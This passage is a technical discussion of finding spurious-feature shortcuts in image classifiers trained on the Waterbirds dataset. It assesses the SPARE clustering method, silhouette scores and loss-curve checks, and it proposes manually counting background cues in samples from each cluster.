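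These figures come from one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur, and Kumar does not compare the method with SPARE under the same conditions. A changed label also does not prove memorisation, because a network that correctly used the beak's shape might change its answer when the beak was blurred. If the shortcut was a fine texture, blurring would destroy it. The method is a promising supplement to early checkpoints, but there is not yet enough evidence to prefer it.

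### When the clusters are not about the shortcut

The main objection to SPARE and its predecessors is that they identify the exceptions poorly when the network learns both features together. Qiu and colleagues also found that resampling with these inaccurate groups did not improve worst-group accuracy.

Yang and colleagues' formulas suggest why. The core feature is clearer in some real birds than in others, and this variation matters more as the network learns to recognise birds. A clearly visible waterbird on land may then get a higher output than a half-hidden one on water, and the clusters will reflect visibility as much as background.

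The silhouette score is only defined for two or more clusters, so k-means will divide each class even if the spurious feature is benign because it is harder to learn than the core feature. The small cluster might then contain blurred or mislabelled photographs, and SPARE would train the network on them more often.

A low silhouette score is an unreliable warning, since SPARE worked well on one of the two Waterbirds classes even though its score was only 0.76. The loss curves are more informative. Nam and colleagues found that the curves for matching and conflict images were almost indistinguishable when the spurious feature was benign. A developer can form the clusters at one checkpoint and plot their average losses at the others. The curves fit a shortcut if the small cluster's loss first rises well above its value in the untrained network and falls only after the large cluster's loss is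 near zero. If both losses fall together from the start, the clusters probably reflect something else. Mislabelled images can also produce the first pattern, so the curves alone can't confirm a shortcut.

The developer should therefore look at about 50 random images from each cluster and record the suspected cue in each image. If 48 waterbirds in the large cluster are on water but only 20 in the small one, the clusters are at least partly about the background. Counts of 48 and 46 would mean that the clusters don't reflect the background, so resampling by cluster is unlikely to remove a background shortcut. Repeating the count on clusters from the untrained network would provide a baseline.
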